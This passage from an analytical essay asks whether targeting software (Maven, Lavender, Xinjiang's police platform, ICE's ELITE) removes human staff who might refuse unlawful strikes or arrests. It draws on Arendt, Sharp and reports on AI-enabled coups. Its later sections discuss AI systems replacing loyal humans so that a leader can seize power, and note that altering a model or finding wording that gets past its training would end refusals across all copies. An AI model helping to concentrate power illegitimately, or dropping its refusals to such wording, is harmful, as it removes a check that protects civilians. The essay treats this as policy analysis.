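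Staff at the air operations centre in Qatar were watching the second drone's video. They saw women, children and wounded people lying by a river bank, and then an American jet appeared and bombed them. One analyst typed into the chat that the bombing had just killed 50 women and children. These analysts had the clearest view, but they had no chance to object because they learned of the strike only when they saw it happen.

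Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer in the centre, told the crews to preserve the video and reported a possible war crime to his superiors. When they did nothing, he went to the Air Force's criminal investigators, who indicated, in Philipps's paraphrase, that they looked into such cases only if they attracted a lot of public attention. The complaint then went to the Pentagon's inspector general, where an evaluator, Gene Tate, found Korsak credible and tried to get the proper authorities to investigate. "They just ignored us," Tate told Schogol (2021), in *The military keeps finding it did nothing wrong when it investigates itself*. Korsak also wrote to Congress. The public learned of the strike in November 2021, more than two and a half years after it happened, when the Times published its investigation.

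A drone operator had also told special operations forces within hours of the strike that civilians might have been present, which led to an internal investigation. Just Security's *Centcom's Full Statement on Baghuz Strike* reproduces the command's findings that the strike killed at least four civilians and more than 60 other people whose status it could not determine. After the investigation, the command required high-definition video for similar strikes and made strike cells coordinate with other drones in the area, so a report from someone who watched the strike led to a rule change. The investigation found no reason to discipline anyone, and the military never formally closed the case, which kept the deaths out of its reports to Congress.

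After the Times article, the defense secretary ordered a new review. The U.S. Army's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022) concluded that the commander had acted reasonably given the information he had and had broken no law. General Michael Garrett, who led the review, agreed with an earlier finding that the complaint to the inspector general was unsubstantiated. He acknowledged delays and failures in reporting but found no attempt to conceal the strike. Human Rights Watch (2022) called the review flawed and noted that the Pentagon had published only a summary.

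Even if Garrett was right about the law, the analyst in Qatar was right that the crowd included civilians, and the public probably learned this only because people went outside the chain of command. Garrett offered his recommendations for the plan the Pentagon was preparing to reduce civilian harm, so the people who disclosed the Baghuz strike had a small part in that reform. ProPublica reported that officials sidelined the reform in 2025.

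Disclosure can have far worse consequences than it had for the people who spoke up about Baghuz. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, gave The Intercept classified documents about American drone strikes, which it published in 2015. In 2021 a US court sentenced him to 45 months in prison.

### Letters of refusal

Other analysts have refused future work without interfering in a particular operation. In September 2014, 43 veterans and reservists of Unit 8200 said in an open letter that they would no longer take part in actions against Palestinians (Institute for Palestine Studies, *Open letter to Prime Minister Netanyahu*, 2014). According to Waters's *An International Right to Privacy* (2019), they objected to mass surveillance of West Bank civilians who had no part in hostilities.

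The letter caused weeks of debate in Israel and, as far as Waters could tell, changed nothing. JTA's *IDF, fellow reservists condemn refusal letter* (2014) reports that ten officers signed it and that the army promised "serious disciplinary action". A former commander of the unit told The Forward's *Behind the Uproar Over Israeli Reservists Who Refuse To Spy on Palestinians* that he would have court-martialled the signatories. The article also describes thousands of the unit's reservists and veterans as angry with the 43 signatories.

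Brookings' *Israeli Intelligence Veterans Refusal Letter* judged the 2014 letter much less important for Israeli society than similar letters from pilots and ground troops. In 2003, 27 Israeli pilots signed a refusal to carry out orders they called illegal, and the air force threw them out (McGreal, 2003, *Israeli pilots’ revolt ruffles feathers*). Middle East Eye's *The disturbing story from within* cites an interview in which Dov Weisglass, an adviser to Prime Minister Ariel Sharon, admitted that the accumulated refusals of those years helped push Sharon to withdraw from Gaza in 2005. This is one adviser's explanation of a decision that had other causes, but he had no obvious reason to flatter the refusers.

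In June 2025, 20 months into the war in Gaza, 41 officers and reservists from the Israeli army's intelligence directorate wrote that they would no longer support combat operations there. According to Polskie Radio's *Israeli intelligence officers refuse Gaza duty, call war ‘illegal’* (2025), they called the government's orders "clearly illegal", the words Lieutenant A had used. No strike is known to have stopped because of their letter. As Israel prepared to expand the war, SpyTalk wrote that no high-ranking officer had refused to take part.

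### Why most analysts comply

Only a small minority of analysts refuse, and some of the reasons the rest continue are ordinary. In testimony republished by ZNetwork, a veteran of Unit 8200 described helping to identify a man near a weapons warehouse in Gaza for assassination. After the strike, the unit learned that the strike had killed a child. The veteran said the atmosphere was like that of an office job. The veteran was uncomfortable with the work but "chose to disconnect from it", putting in the hours and going home.

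Loyalty and career concerns also discourage refusal. The Los Angeles Times article *Israeli intelligence reservists decry treatment of Palestinians* (2014) called that year's letter a rare case of dissent in a unit whose members stay close for life and have built much of Israel's technology industry through those ties. A member who refuses risks friendships and future jobs as well as a military post.

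Many analysts also don't know what their work will be used for. The analyst in Indiana could not hear that a missile was about to launch, and the staff in Qatar did not know that a strike was coming. An analyst who translates one telephone call may never learn that it helped to place a bomb, so someone who might have refused never gets the chance.

A large staff does not guarantee that anyone objects in time. Israel's targets division had hundreds of members, but the known doubts of Israeli intelligence staff about the bombing of Gaza mostly came out later, in interviews with journalists.

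### How often objections work

Nobody has published a count of the strikes that armed forces cancelled or delayed because an analyst objected. The known cases are also a biased sample, because a strike that kills civilians may leave witnesses, an investigation and a transcript, while one called off after an analyst reports seeing children may leave only a line in a classified log. The failures at Uruzgan and Baghuz therefore don't show how often such warnings fail.

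Indirect evidence suggests that objections sometimes work. The Marine battalion in Helmand probably wouldn't have written a rule against delays caused by analysts' comments if those comments had never delayed anything. Talon Anvil would have had little reason to call its strikes self-defence if the approving commanders had always said yes. This evidence doesn't show how many of the delays protected civilians and how many let armed fighters escape.

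The cases are more informative about who can act as a check. The lieutenant and the pilots could stop an attack, at least for a while, because it needed something only they could supply at that moment. The commanders who approved ordinary strikes in Syria could stop one because the cell had to wait for their answer. Korsak and the others could expose a strike because they had seen the evidence and were willing to take it outside their own command. The video analysts were the weakest check because what they said reached the decision-maker through someone else, who could leave it out.

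Software that combines every feed and message on one screen could strengthen the video analysts' position. The commander at Khod might have read for himself that the vehicles were too far away to be flanking him, and the strike cell at Baghuz might have seen the better video. But the same software would probably have sent the information about the Nablus office straight to the planners, so Lieutenant A could not have withheld it.

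## How does a smaller staff change the chance that someone refuses?

Lieutenant A could stop the attack on Nablus because the air force needed something only he could supply. Some political theorists think every ruler is similarly dependent and can use force only while enough people are willing to help. If they are right, software that does those people's work weakens this limit on violence, even if nobody bought it for that purpose.

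### Why rulers need other people

The best-known version of the idea comes from the philosopher Hannah Arendt. In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), later expanded into the book *On Violence*, she argued that power comes from people acting together and always needs numbers, while violence relies on tools, so a few people can sometimes use it without wider support. Governments nearly always have far better weapons than their opponents, but only as long as soldiers and police are willing to use them does this help. In the Hungarian revolution, she wrote, arms changed hands within hours. During the 1968 student protests in France, President de Gaulle went to see his generals at night. Arendt thought he went to win their support with concessions because he could not simply command it.

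Arendt thought only robot soldiers could change this, because they would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man with a pushbutton destroy whomever he pleased. She also quoted a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years", but 57 years later they have not. *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination* (Berkowitz, 2022) applies her passage on robot soldiers to AI and drones.

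Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent resistance, lists six sources of a ruler's power in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990): authority, the number of people who help, their skills and knowledge, habits of obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six depend on cooperation, since even punishing people who disobey takes help from people who obey. The more closely a ruler wants to control a society, the more helpers he needs.

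Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar applied this reasoning to advanced AI in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that a leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone, and then seize power without persuading anyone. They cite soldiers who refused to join coups, whistleblowers in companies, and autocrats who had to keep the army's support as evidence that human reluctance has limited leaders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slower process that doesn't require anyone to plot a coup. States have extended rights to their citizens partly because they needed them as workers and soldiers, so this incentive could weaken as AI takes over those jobs.

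Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, whose model has done Maven's text work, has a similar worry. Magee quotes him saying that autocracies are limited by "the need to have humans carry out their orders".

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Leaders who want to use force on a large scale need many people to help them.
2. Some of those people may refuse, and leaders hold back partly because they know this.
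3. Machines can take over those people's work.
4. The machines will do whatever the person controlling them orders.
5. Therefore, replacing the people with machines removes a limit on what leaders can do.

History supports the claim that leaders need helpers, but the claim that machines can replace those helpers is weaker, at least for now. Davidson and his colleagues write about AI that surpasses top human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers, and they say the dangers they describe depend on abilities far beyond those of AI in 2025. Maven and Lavender do not hold ground or arrest members of parliament. Still, a headquarters that needs fewer people has fewer who could refuse.

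### How much the number of people matters

The Army's disputed comparison of 2,000 people with 20 serves here purely as an illustration. If each person independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of objecting to an order, the chance that all 2,000 stay silent is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 14 per cent. The chance that at least one person objects is therefore about 86 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for a staff of 20. In this example, cutting the staff to a hundredth of its size cuts the chance of an objection by a factor of about 44.

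But people's objections to the same order aren't independent. An attack on an ammunition store may trouble nobody, while an attack on a crowded clinic may trouble nearly everyone. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of orders seem wrong to the staff, that each person has a 2 per cent chance of objecting to such an order, and that nobody objects to the rest. The average person still objects to one order in 1,000, since 2 per cent of 5 per cent is 0.1 per cent.

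| Staff | At least one objection, if people judge separately | At least one objection, if they share a view | The same, counting only orders that seem wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 86% | 5.0% | Almost 100% |
| 200 | 18% | 4.9% | 98% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 1.7% | 33% |

The gap between the largest and smallest staff shrinks to threefold when people share a view, because their objections fall on the same orders. Under both assumptions, 2,000 people make an average of two objections per order. If they judge separately, those objections are spread over most of the orders, but if they share a view, about 40 people object to each order that seems wrong and nobody objects to the rest. One objection is enough to count, so the other 39 don't raise the chance of a refusal. In the staff of 20, more than one person rarely objects to the same order, so its figure hardly changes.

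The shared view is more realistic. If 2,000 people had judged each of the Iran campaign's 13,000 targets separately, at these odds more than 11,000 attacks would have drawn an objection, and no headquarters could work like that. The shared view also suggests that cutting a staff from 2,000 to 200 lowers the chance of a refusal very little, while cutting it from 200 to 20 lowers it a lot. If Joe O'Callaghan's estimate that Maven lets one-tenth of the people plan a war is right, and 200 people still look at each order, most of the protection remains.

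The gap is only threefold if people willing to object are fairly common. If one person in 5,000 would speak up about an order that seemed wrong, instead of one in 50, someone on the large staff would object to 33 per cent of such orders and someone on the small staff to 0.4 per cent, a gap of about 80-fold. Nobody has measured the true rate. The 43 members of Unit 8200 who signed the 2014 letter were probably at most about 2 per cent of its reservists and veterans, who numbered in the thousands. Signing a public letter takes more courage than raising a doubt at work, but a doubt is easier to ignore.

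### When one refusal is not enough

Davidson and his colleagues cite the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973 as an example of refusal. President Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line carried out the order that evening. The public anger that followed forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

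Sharp thought this was what normally happened to isolated refusals. He wrote that people without an organisation of their own "can be dealt with one by one", so refusal has to be widespread and continue despite punishment. This suggests that a small staff is even less likely to block an order than the threefold gap implies. If a commander can replace one objector but not two, a staff of 20 would block 6 per cent of the orders that seem wrong to it. If blocking an order takes three objectors, that falls to 0.7 per cent. A staff of 2,000, with its 40 objectors, would still block nearly all such orders.

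Many people in a large staff do the same job, so each is easier to replace. Suppose a strike takes 20 steps and the large staff has 100 people qualified for each. Forty objectors scattered among the steps would not stop the strike, because every step would still have plenty of willing people. RAND counted up to ten pilots and ten sensor operators behind one drone orbit, so a commander could probably find a substitute for any one of them within a shift. If the small staff has one person per step, a single refusal halts the work until someone else arrives, so a refusal is more likely to delay the smaller staff.

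The number of people matters less than how many of them a commander can't do without. Sharp made the same point about rulers, arguing that the more they depend on the people who disobey, the more the disobedience thwarts them. A strike needs someone to supply the coordinates of a building and someone to release the weapon or delegate its release, but it can go ahead without vetting or the lawyer's agreement.

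Software can turn a step that needed a person into one that doesn't. In the 18th Airborne Corps' demonstration, AI cut the points where the process waited for a person from six to two. If the person at each point had a 2 per cent chance of refusing an order that seemed wrong, and any refusal would stop it, the chance of the order being stopped would fall from 11 per cent to 4 per cent. The total number of people at the headquarters would not affect this result.

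The two remaining points could also be the ones where people know least or are most likely to agree with the order. The 2 per cent figure assumes an average person.

### Who gets chosen, and who hears

A commander who needs only 20 people can choose them carefully. Suppose he takes people who have worked with him before, and this halves the chance that each would object to an order that seems wrong, from 2 to 1 per cent. The chance of at least one objection falls from 33 to 18 per cent. With a staff of 2,000, the same screening would make almost no difference, and he would probably struggle to find that many people he trusted. A commander who picks people for their skill and enthusiasm may get a similar result without intending to silence anyone. Talon Anvil, for example, drew mainly on one elite unit.

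Sharp noted that when part of a population rejects a ruler, another part often stays loyal and can be used against the rest. Davidson and his colleagues add that a leader who had seized power could later replace even those supporters with AI systems, and would then not need to keep anyone satisfied.

An objection also has to reach someone who can act on it. When every message must go through a drone crew, as at Uruzgan, adding more people who could object doesn't help. A small team has an advantage here, because 20 people in one room can hear each other, and a commander can't easily claim he missed what the analyst beside him said.

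A commander can get around a refusal by replacing the person who refuses, but can't undo a leak that way. One person is enough to expose a strike, and that person may have years to decide. The number of people who know about a strike therefore affects the chance that someone exposes it more than the chance that someone stops it. The analysts in Qatar who saw the bombs fall at Baghuz were not part of the cell that ordered the strike. If software had analyzed the second drone's video instead, the strike might have had no American witnesses outside the cell.

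Preparations are also harder to keep secret when more people witness them. Davidson and his colleagues observe that nobody can build a private army unnoticed today, because the work takes many people a long time. They worry that AI could one day design and manufacture weapons without workers who might report the work.

### Do analysts go first?

The public record shows software such as Maven taking over analysts' work more clearly than their jobs, so it only partly supports the view that the people who might refuse are disappearing. Analysts were also not always the first to be replaced, because commanders have had cruise missiles for decades and can use them for some attacks without aircrew.

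Armed forces as a whole still need many people. Ferguson (2025), in *Ghost in the Machine*, argues that Western governments put too much faith in unmanned weapons, and that wars between well-matched enemies end up needing large numbers of soldiers. He lists forecasts of the opposite, including an American general's 2014 suggestion that robots could replace a quarter of combat troops by 2030 and a British intelligence analyst's 2017 prediction that the US military would have more combat robots than soldiers by 2025. In 2024 the US military still had 1.28 million people on active duty, while Replicator, the Pentagon's main programme for cheap drones, aimed for tens of thousands of machines. The US Army alone had roughly 1.28 million people in 1955, but the decline since then has causes other than AI. The services missed their 2023 recruiting goals by 41,000 people, partly because of poor living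 conditions for military families.

The people who remain include pilots, the crews who load bombs, and commanders. Some of them have more power to stop a strike than any analyst, but they usually know less about the target.

| Person | What a refusal could hold up | What the person usually knows about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Video analyst | Nothing formally, though others may wait if the description is doubtful | What hours of footage show |
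| Commander | The whole strike | A summary prepared by others |
| Pilot | One aircraft's bombs | Coordinates, a short description and the view on arrival |
| Bomb loader | One aircraft, until a colleague takes over | Almost nothing |

A pilot who receives a list of 12 buildings can refuse to bomb any of them, but he needs a reason to single one out. An analyst's note that the ninth building is a "possible clinic" gives him one. If the software has dropped that note from its summary, he will probably bomb the ninth building along with the others. Losing an analyst can therefore lead to fewer refusals by the remaining people, even though their authority to refuse hasn't changed.

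A smaller staff has less effect on objections to a whole war. The 27 Israeli pilots who refused in 2003 did not need a target folder to judge their orders illegal, and a soldier ordered to surround the parliament can also see what is happening. Arendt's warning about robots therefore concerns different people from those whose work Maven does. A leader who wanted to remove the soldiers who might refuse to join a coup would need machines that can take their place, but he could remove the people who might notice that a warehouse is full of families with software that already exists, if he also chose not to have anyone check its output.

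### Are many people more responsible than a few?

A large staff may contain many people who could object and still produce no objections, because the more people who could act, the less responsible each feels for acting. This is called diffusion of responsibility. Arendt's warning about robots seems to favour large staffs, but she also made this argument against them in the same essay. She described bureaucracy as "the rule by Nobody", a system of offices in which no person can be held responsible, and thought this made it the most tyrannical form of rule.

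In the shared-view example, each member of the small staff has a one in 50 chance of objecting to an order that seems wrong. Each member of the large staff would have to be a hundred times less willing to object, with a one in 5,000 chance, before the large staff was no more likely than the small one to produce an objection. If they were only ten times less willing, at least one of them would still object 98 per cent of the time.

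A hundredfold drop in staff overstates the change for a given target, because most of a large headquarters has nothing to do with that target. Suppose only 50 of the 2,000 knew anything about the warehouse. The chance that at least one of them would object to a wrong-seeming order would be 64 per cent, against 33 per cent for a staff of 20. If belonging to a crowd also made each of the 50 half as willing to speak, the chance would fall from 64 to 39 per cent. So for a single target, diffusion of responsibility could plausibly wipe out most of the advantage of a large staff.

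A small team could make responsibility clearer, since 20 people may all know who checked the building and who approved the strike. But they won't necessarily feel responsible. The officers who handled Lavender's names each answered only one narrow question. Talon Anvil's members knew who was choosing the targets, but still called most of their strikes self-defence. Knowing who is responsible restrains people if they expect to be questioned about their decisions.

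Software could record which files a person opened, how long they looked, and who approved the target, whereas paper and telephone calls leave much less of a record. Investigators could follow the misunderstandings at Uruzgan almost minute by minute because the messages and radio calls were preserved. A leader planning something illegal might fear a complete record more than a roomful of colleagues who can be transferred or intimidated.

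However, somebody outside the command has to read the record. The Pentagon, for instance, has withheld its report on Minab. Davidson and his colleagues recommend that several independent groups, including legislators and auditors, see the logs of powerful AI systems. Without outside readers, a log may make refusals rarer, because a commander can see which analysts hesitate longest and leave them out when he chooses his next 20.

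Another reply is that AI gives rulers less control than the argument implies. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, in the Journal of Democracy, points out that frightened people hide what they think, so systems trained on their behaviour learn from misleading data. The errors also do political damage, for instance when facial recognition picks out the wrong neighbour. This is a good reason to doubt that a ruler with such software would always know whom to fear. It is weaker evidence that he would be restrained, since he could accept the mistakes, as Israeli officers say their army accepted Lavender's.

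Rulers would also still depend on the engineers who build and repair the systems. Sharp lists skills and knowledge among the sources of a ruler's power, and engineers supply both. A few dozen of them might be harder to replace than a thousand soldiers. Davidson and his colleagues fear that this dependence would end too, once AI can develop AI.

### Software that declines an order

The argument depends on machines obeying whoever controls them, but developers can train software to refuse some requests. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes the document describing how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The document compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

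It is doubtful that this would work in an armed force. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that people expect human subordinates to question illegal orders, such as commands to harm innocent civilians, and that current AI may lack the judgment to do so. Davidson and his colleagues point out that an AI system knows less about its situation than a person would and is easier to deceive. If an operator types that a building is an empty barracks, the system may be unable to find out that it's a school. Officers may also not want weapons that challenge their orders, and today's military systems leave questions of legality to their operators.

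Copies of one model would also be an extreme version of the staff with a shared view. Given the same order and the same information, 2,000 copies would nearly all refuse or nearly all comply. If they refused, a commander could not deal with them one by one. But if someone altered the model, or found a wording that got past its training, all 2,000 would stop refusing at once. Davidson and his colleagues suggest buying military AI from several independent developers, so that one change could not affect every system. They also propose limiting how many autonomous weapons one person can command and, more tentatively, having only human soldiers deal with an uprising at home.

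*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control of nuclear weapons was necessary to avoid a world war. It suggests that each country may want to insist that its adversaries keep people in charge, because a country is safer if someone on the other side can refuse. An agreement to keep people in charge would be hard to verify. Inspectors could count the people in a control room, but it would be much harder to tell whether those people were judging their orders or only accepting them.

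## What happens when software picks people for arrest at home?

Maven and Lavender helped armed forces attack people outside their own countries, but the argument that rulers depend on people who might refuse is mainly about whether a leader could turn force on his own population, as anyone seizing power would have to. At home, states mostly arrest people instead of bombing them, and arrests take a lot of labour because someone has to find the house, knock on the door, take the person away and guard them afterwards. Software could therefore replace many analysts and still leave most of the people who might refuse in place.

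There is no documented case of targeting software helping someone seize power. The best evidence comes from two established governments that used software to find people to arrest, China in its north-western region of Xinjiang and the United States in immigration enforcement. The two cases differ enormously in scale and severity.

### The platform in Xinjiang

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang. In 2009 Uyghur rioters killed nearly 200 people in the regional capital, most of them Han Chinese, and from 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities. The government responded with a campaign against "violent terrorism" and, by credible estimates, held up to a million people in "political education" camps.

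Police in Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, built by a state-owned military contractor, to choose people to investigate. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that connects officials to the platform and hired a Berlin security company to reverse-engineer it. It published the results in 2019 as *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The researchers could not log in or reach the central servers, so they learned more about the tasks officials received through the app than about how the central system worked.

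The platform linked information to each person's national identity number. It drew on face-recognition cameras, checkpoints, devices that pick up the identifiers of nearby phones, parcel deliveries and electricity meters. Drivers had to swipe an identity card to buy petrol. Officials who visited people's homes added details such as height, blood type and the colour of the family car.

If a farmer borrowed his neighbour's car and filled the tank, the system would detect that the buyer wasn't the registered owner and send an officer an "investigative mission". The officer would visit the farmer, pick an explanation from a menu and record whether the matter seemed suspicious. Unusually high electricity use, a phone that went offline, a long stay abroad, or leaving one's registered district without permission could also trigger a mission. The system's app listed 51 suspicious internet tools,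 including WhatsApp. Some people came under investigation because a relative had got a new phone number.

Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the system seemed to consist of simple rules of the form "if a, then b", but could not tell how far the central platform used anything more advanced. James Mulvenon, an expert on Chinese government documents, called it a "cybernetic brain" that substitutes AI for human judgment. The code fits Human Rights Watch's description better. If that description is right, a state can select people on this scale without advanced AI, as long as it can link its records and has enough staff to follow the leads.

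### One week in June 2017

In 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published a set of leaked Chinese documents, including four secret bulletins about the platform. According to ICIJ's *Read the China Cables Documents*, the leak came through a chain of exiled Uyghurs. Several experts judged the documents authentic, and two people who had previously seen the signature of Zhu Hailun, the region's security chief, recognised it on the documents. The Chinese government called them "pure fabrication" and said that the centres taught job skills and had ended terrorist attacks.

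In one of the bulletins, Zhu reported what happened to 24,412 "suspicious" people the platform had listed in about a week. ICIJ reported the main figures, and The Irish Times' *China Cables* gave a fuller breakdown.

| What officials did | People | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put them under preventative surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
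| Detained them on criminal grounds | 706 | 3% |
| Unexplained (the remainder) | 419 | 2% |

The Irish Times concluded that officials thought almost everyone on the list worth detaining. Officials detained two-thirds, but the newspaper's conclusion holds up if they would also have detained the 5,508 had they been able to. The reasons ICIJ gives for the gap support this. Officials could not find some people, others had died while someone else went on using their identity cards, and some students and government officials were "difficult to handle". None of these reasons amounts to finding someone innocent. At most 419 people, fewer than one in 50, can have come off the list with no further action.

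The list covered only four prefectures in southern Xinjiang. At that week's rate, officials would have sent about 815,000 people to the camps in a year, which is close to outside estimates. But nobody has published figures for enough other weeks to know whether that week was typical.

Other documents make it hard to believe that the clearance rate was so low because the list was very accurate. In a bulletin written days later, Zhu reported that 1,869,100 Uyghurs in Xinjiang had used a file-sharing app called Zapya and that 32 of them, or about one in 58,000, had joined terrorist organisations. Under the documents' instructions, officials also had to detain people unless they could rule out suspicion, which put the burden of proof on the suspect.

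A leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture shows what officials treated as suspicious. According to Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020), the authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about a tenth of the detentions, and did not accuse those people of any violence. About four in five of them were on the list because of something a relative had done. One woman's entry recorded four calls from a foreign number, timed to the second. When Human Rights Watch rang the number, her sister answered. The spreadsheet includes only people whom officials detained, so it doesn't show how many others they questioned and let go.

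### Who did the work

In Xinjiang the platform produced names and tasks, and people did nearly everything else. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials from government agencies, state companies and public institutions to visit homes and gather information. Others staffed the checkpoints and the camps, where the rules required patrols, guard posts and double-locked dormitory doors.

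These numbers would have allowed real checks. For two officials to spend an hour with each of the 24,412 people, about 870 officials would have had to work eight hours a day that week. Even if officials did make all those visits, they cleared almost nobody. This is evidence against the idea that a large staff restrains a government simply because it is large.

The officials had strong reasons to comply. The campaign also detained officials whom the authorities thought disloyal, and those from ethnic minorities were most at risk. The app logged officials' locations when they submitted reports, and supervisors could use it to score them on their tasks. At checkpoints, an alert could come with an instruction to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them at once. Many officials also handled only one step, so whoever visited the farmer and marked him as suspicious did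 not have to take him away.

But one official told Human Rights Watch in 2019 how he and his colleagues had evaded the system. At first, if they marked someone as suspicious, the police and the village committee came for that person. Later there were arrest quotas, and officials took in drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. After that, he and his colleagues rarely marked anyone. If the system had lost track of a villager, they asked him whether he had been working in the fields, waited for a yes and filled in the form. The official wasn't sure whether they did this out of conscience or exhaustion.

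This is only one man's account, but it describes the reverse of what happened to the American targeter who accepted one Maven suggestion after another. Both were getting through a queue with little thought, but the targeter's quick answer moved a target towards a strike, while the quick answer in the villages closed the case. A tired reviewer's mistakes may therefore depend on which answer the form's designer made easiest.

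Human Rights Watch expected that the authorities might later collect some of this information automatically. If the farmer's phone showed he had been in his field, the system might clear him without a visit. If he had left the phone at home, no official would be there to suggest the right answer.

### Finding people to deport

In January 2026, 404 Media's *ELITE* revealed a tool that Palantir was working on for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants. The article drew on internal ICE material, public procurement records and an ICE official's sworn testimony. The tool, also called ELITE, maps possible deportation targets, opens a dossier on each person and gives a "confidence score" for their current address. Some addresses come from the federal health department. EFF, a digital rights group, notes that this department includes Medicaid,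 the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

ELITE's score is therefore narrower than Lavender's, since it estimates only whether a person lives at an address, not whether the government may deport them. But officers can also use the map to choose neighbourhoods. *Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026), a blog post hostile to the tool, quotes the official's testimony from a case in Oregon. He said officers would go to a "more dense population" and would skip a house with a single pin and a 10 per cent chance that the person lived there.

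Suppose a street has 20 pins, each with a 10 per cent score. Officers who visited all 20 addresses would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one person they were looking for, but on average they would knock on 18 wrong doors. They could also come across people who were never on the map. The scores are a much stronger reason to visit the street than to visit any one house. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* argues that this preference for neighbourhoods over particular addresses strains constitutional limits on arrest.

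ICE and its supplier, Palantir, describe ELITE more modestly. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, calls the tool's output "normalized address data" that is not meant to be a "principal basis" for legally significant decisions. According to Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, that description keeps ELITE out of the "high impact" category of AI, which has stricter rules. Palantir said in a statement quoted by Skinner that the tool is not for ranking places where ICE might find many people to detain. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has denied building a database that could be used for surveillance.

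The Oregon testimony contradicts Palantir's statement about how officers use the tool, though the company may be right about what it intended. Staff at Central Command also expected Maven to do things its supplier had not promised.

ICE says that Palantir's software finds people. Latin Times' *ICE Agents Now Have Access to Data on 20 Million People* relays remarks by Matthew Elliston, an ICE assistant director, that attendees of a Phoenix trade show passed to 404 Media. He said officers now locate their targets nearly 80 per cent of the time, up from about 27 per cent, and that investigations that took hours now take 10 to 15 minutes. He published no data. His figures show how often ICE found its targets, but not how many of them it was right to arrest.

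The public doesn't know who reviews a lead before officers act on it, though someone at least chooses where to send the team. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues write that outsiders still don't know how accurate the tool is, what safeguards exist for human review, how officers are trained or what role the tool actually plays in arrests. ICE has also bought ImmigrationOS, a Palantir platform meant to combine raid approvals, detainee processing and legal paperwork, so a reviewer might eventually see the lead and the raid approval form on the same screen. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, reports that the government never published the legally required privacy assessment for ELITE, and that new staff could use ELITE before they had passed background checks.

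### Arrests compared with strikes

| | Wartime strikes | Xinjiang | US immigration arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review beforehand | A military lawyer advises and the commander decides | Police and officials decide alone | Often a warrant that the agency issues itself, without a judge |
| What the public can see | Little, and often years later | Arrests are visible locally, but the system became known through leaks | Arrests, protests, court testimony and leaks |
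| Enforcers' ties to the people they target | Usually none | Mixed, since some officials belong to the same minorities | Usually weak, especially when agents come from elsewhere |
| Whether anyone can undo an error | Not for the dead | Release is possible, but suspicion can persist | Release is possible, but deportation is harder to reverse |

Legal review in China and the United States differs more in practice than on paper. China's constitution requires a prosecutor or a court to approve every arrest, but Human Rights Watch found no sign that either took part in the Xinjiang detentions. In the United States, a court case produced the sworn testimony about ELITE, and 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE* describes a suit by the group Just Futures Law for the contracts and training material. A court can order a detainee's release, but it usually hears the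 case only after the arrest and may never learn which pins led officers to that street.

An arrest at home also has witnesses who speak the same language as the government's critics. Raids in Minneapolis drew widespread protests, but people in Xinjiang who knew that their neighbours were disappearing were too frightened to object. Tursunay Ziavdun, who spent 11 months in a camp, recalled that acquaintances greeted one another with surprise at still being free. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst who studies Chinese surveillance, thinks the apparent randomness helped to spread that fear, in which case making arrests visible strengthened the government's control.

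People under arrest can explain themselves, which the men in the vehicle at Barisha could not, but that helps only if somebody listens. Police in Xinjiang questioned one man about WhatsApp on his phone, and he told them it had come preinstalled. They asked for a receipt and his wife sent one from abroad, but they soon took him to a camp anyway. Another man, whom the police had released, set off an alarm when he entered a shopping centre a week later. Officers told him the list changed daily and he had better stay at home. Xinjiang has no formal procedure for seeing or correcting what the platform holds.

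Arrests can also lead to deaths. A former detainee told a US commission that she had seen nine women die in a Xinjiang camp. In January 2026 an ICE officer in Minneapolis shot dead Renee Nicole Good, a 37-year-old American citizen, though nothing published connects her death to ELITE.

Enforcers' ties to the people they are told to arrest matter most in a seizure of power, because the leader would have to send police and soldiers against people much like themselves. These two cases are least informative about such ties, because both governments were already in control and used the software on a minority or on people without citizenship. Ties did not always protect people in Xinjiang, where officials had to stay regularly in Muslim families' homes and reported what they learned there.

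Software could weaken the protection that people get from their ties to local police. A government that wants to arrest people in an unfamiliar city has traditionally needed local police who know the streets and the families, and those police can stall. Officers from a thousand miles away depend less on local police when they have a map of names and addresses on a phone. The government would still need many officers, but it could choose ones with no friends in the city.

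## Can the companies that supply the software refuse?

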